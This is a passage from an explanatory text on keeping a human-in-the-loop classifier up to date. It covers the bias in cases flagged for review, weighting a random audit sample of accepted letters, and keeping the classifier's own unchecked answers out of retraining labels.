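But flagged cases are not typical. In the endoscopy study, the deferred cases contained most of the abnormalities not yet found. A classifier retrained mainly on such cases could overestimate how common abnormalities are and give them probabilities that are too high. And if the flagged cases are the only new data, they include none of the system's confident errors, which would be the most useful for retraining.

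The random audit sample helps with both problems. Suppose the builder has labels for all 1,140 flagged letters and for 600 of the 8,860 accepted ones. Each audited letter represents about 15 accepted letters, so giving it a weight of 15 in training restores roughly the original mix. But large weights also magnify mistakes in the audited labels, so the builder can use smaller weights in training and keep the full ones for calibration and for estimating error rates.

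Accepted answers should not return to the training data as labels unless someone has checked them. If the classifier confidently reads barred sevens as fours, training on those answers would repeat the mistake in the next version. A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer and agrees too readily can also pass on errors, so it is worth recording who supplied each label and whether they had seen the prediction. The builder should also keep some audited cases out of training, since they are the only fair test of the next version.

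The labels also show which repair the system needs. If the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones but the error rate at each confidence level has changed, recalibrating and resetting the threshold may be enough. If confident errors have appeared on a new kind of input, the classifier needs training examples of that kind, real ones where possible. Until those are available, the system can send all such inputs to a person, provided it can identify them. A retrained version needs its own calibration, threshold and silent run before it replaces the old one.
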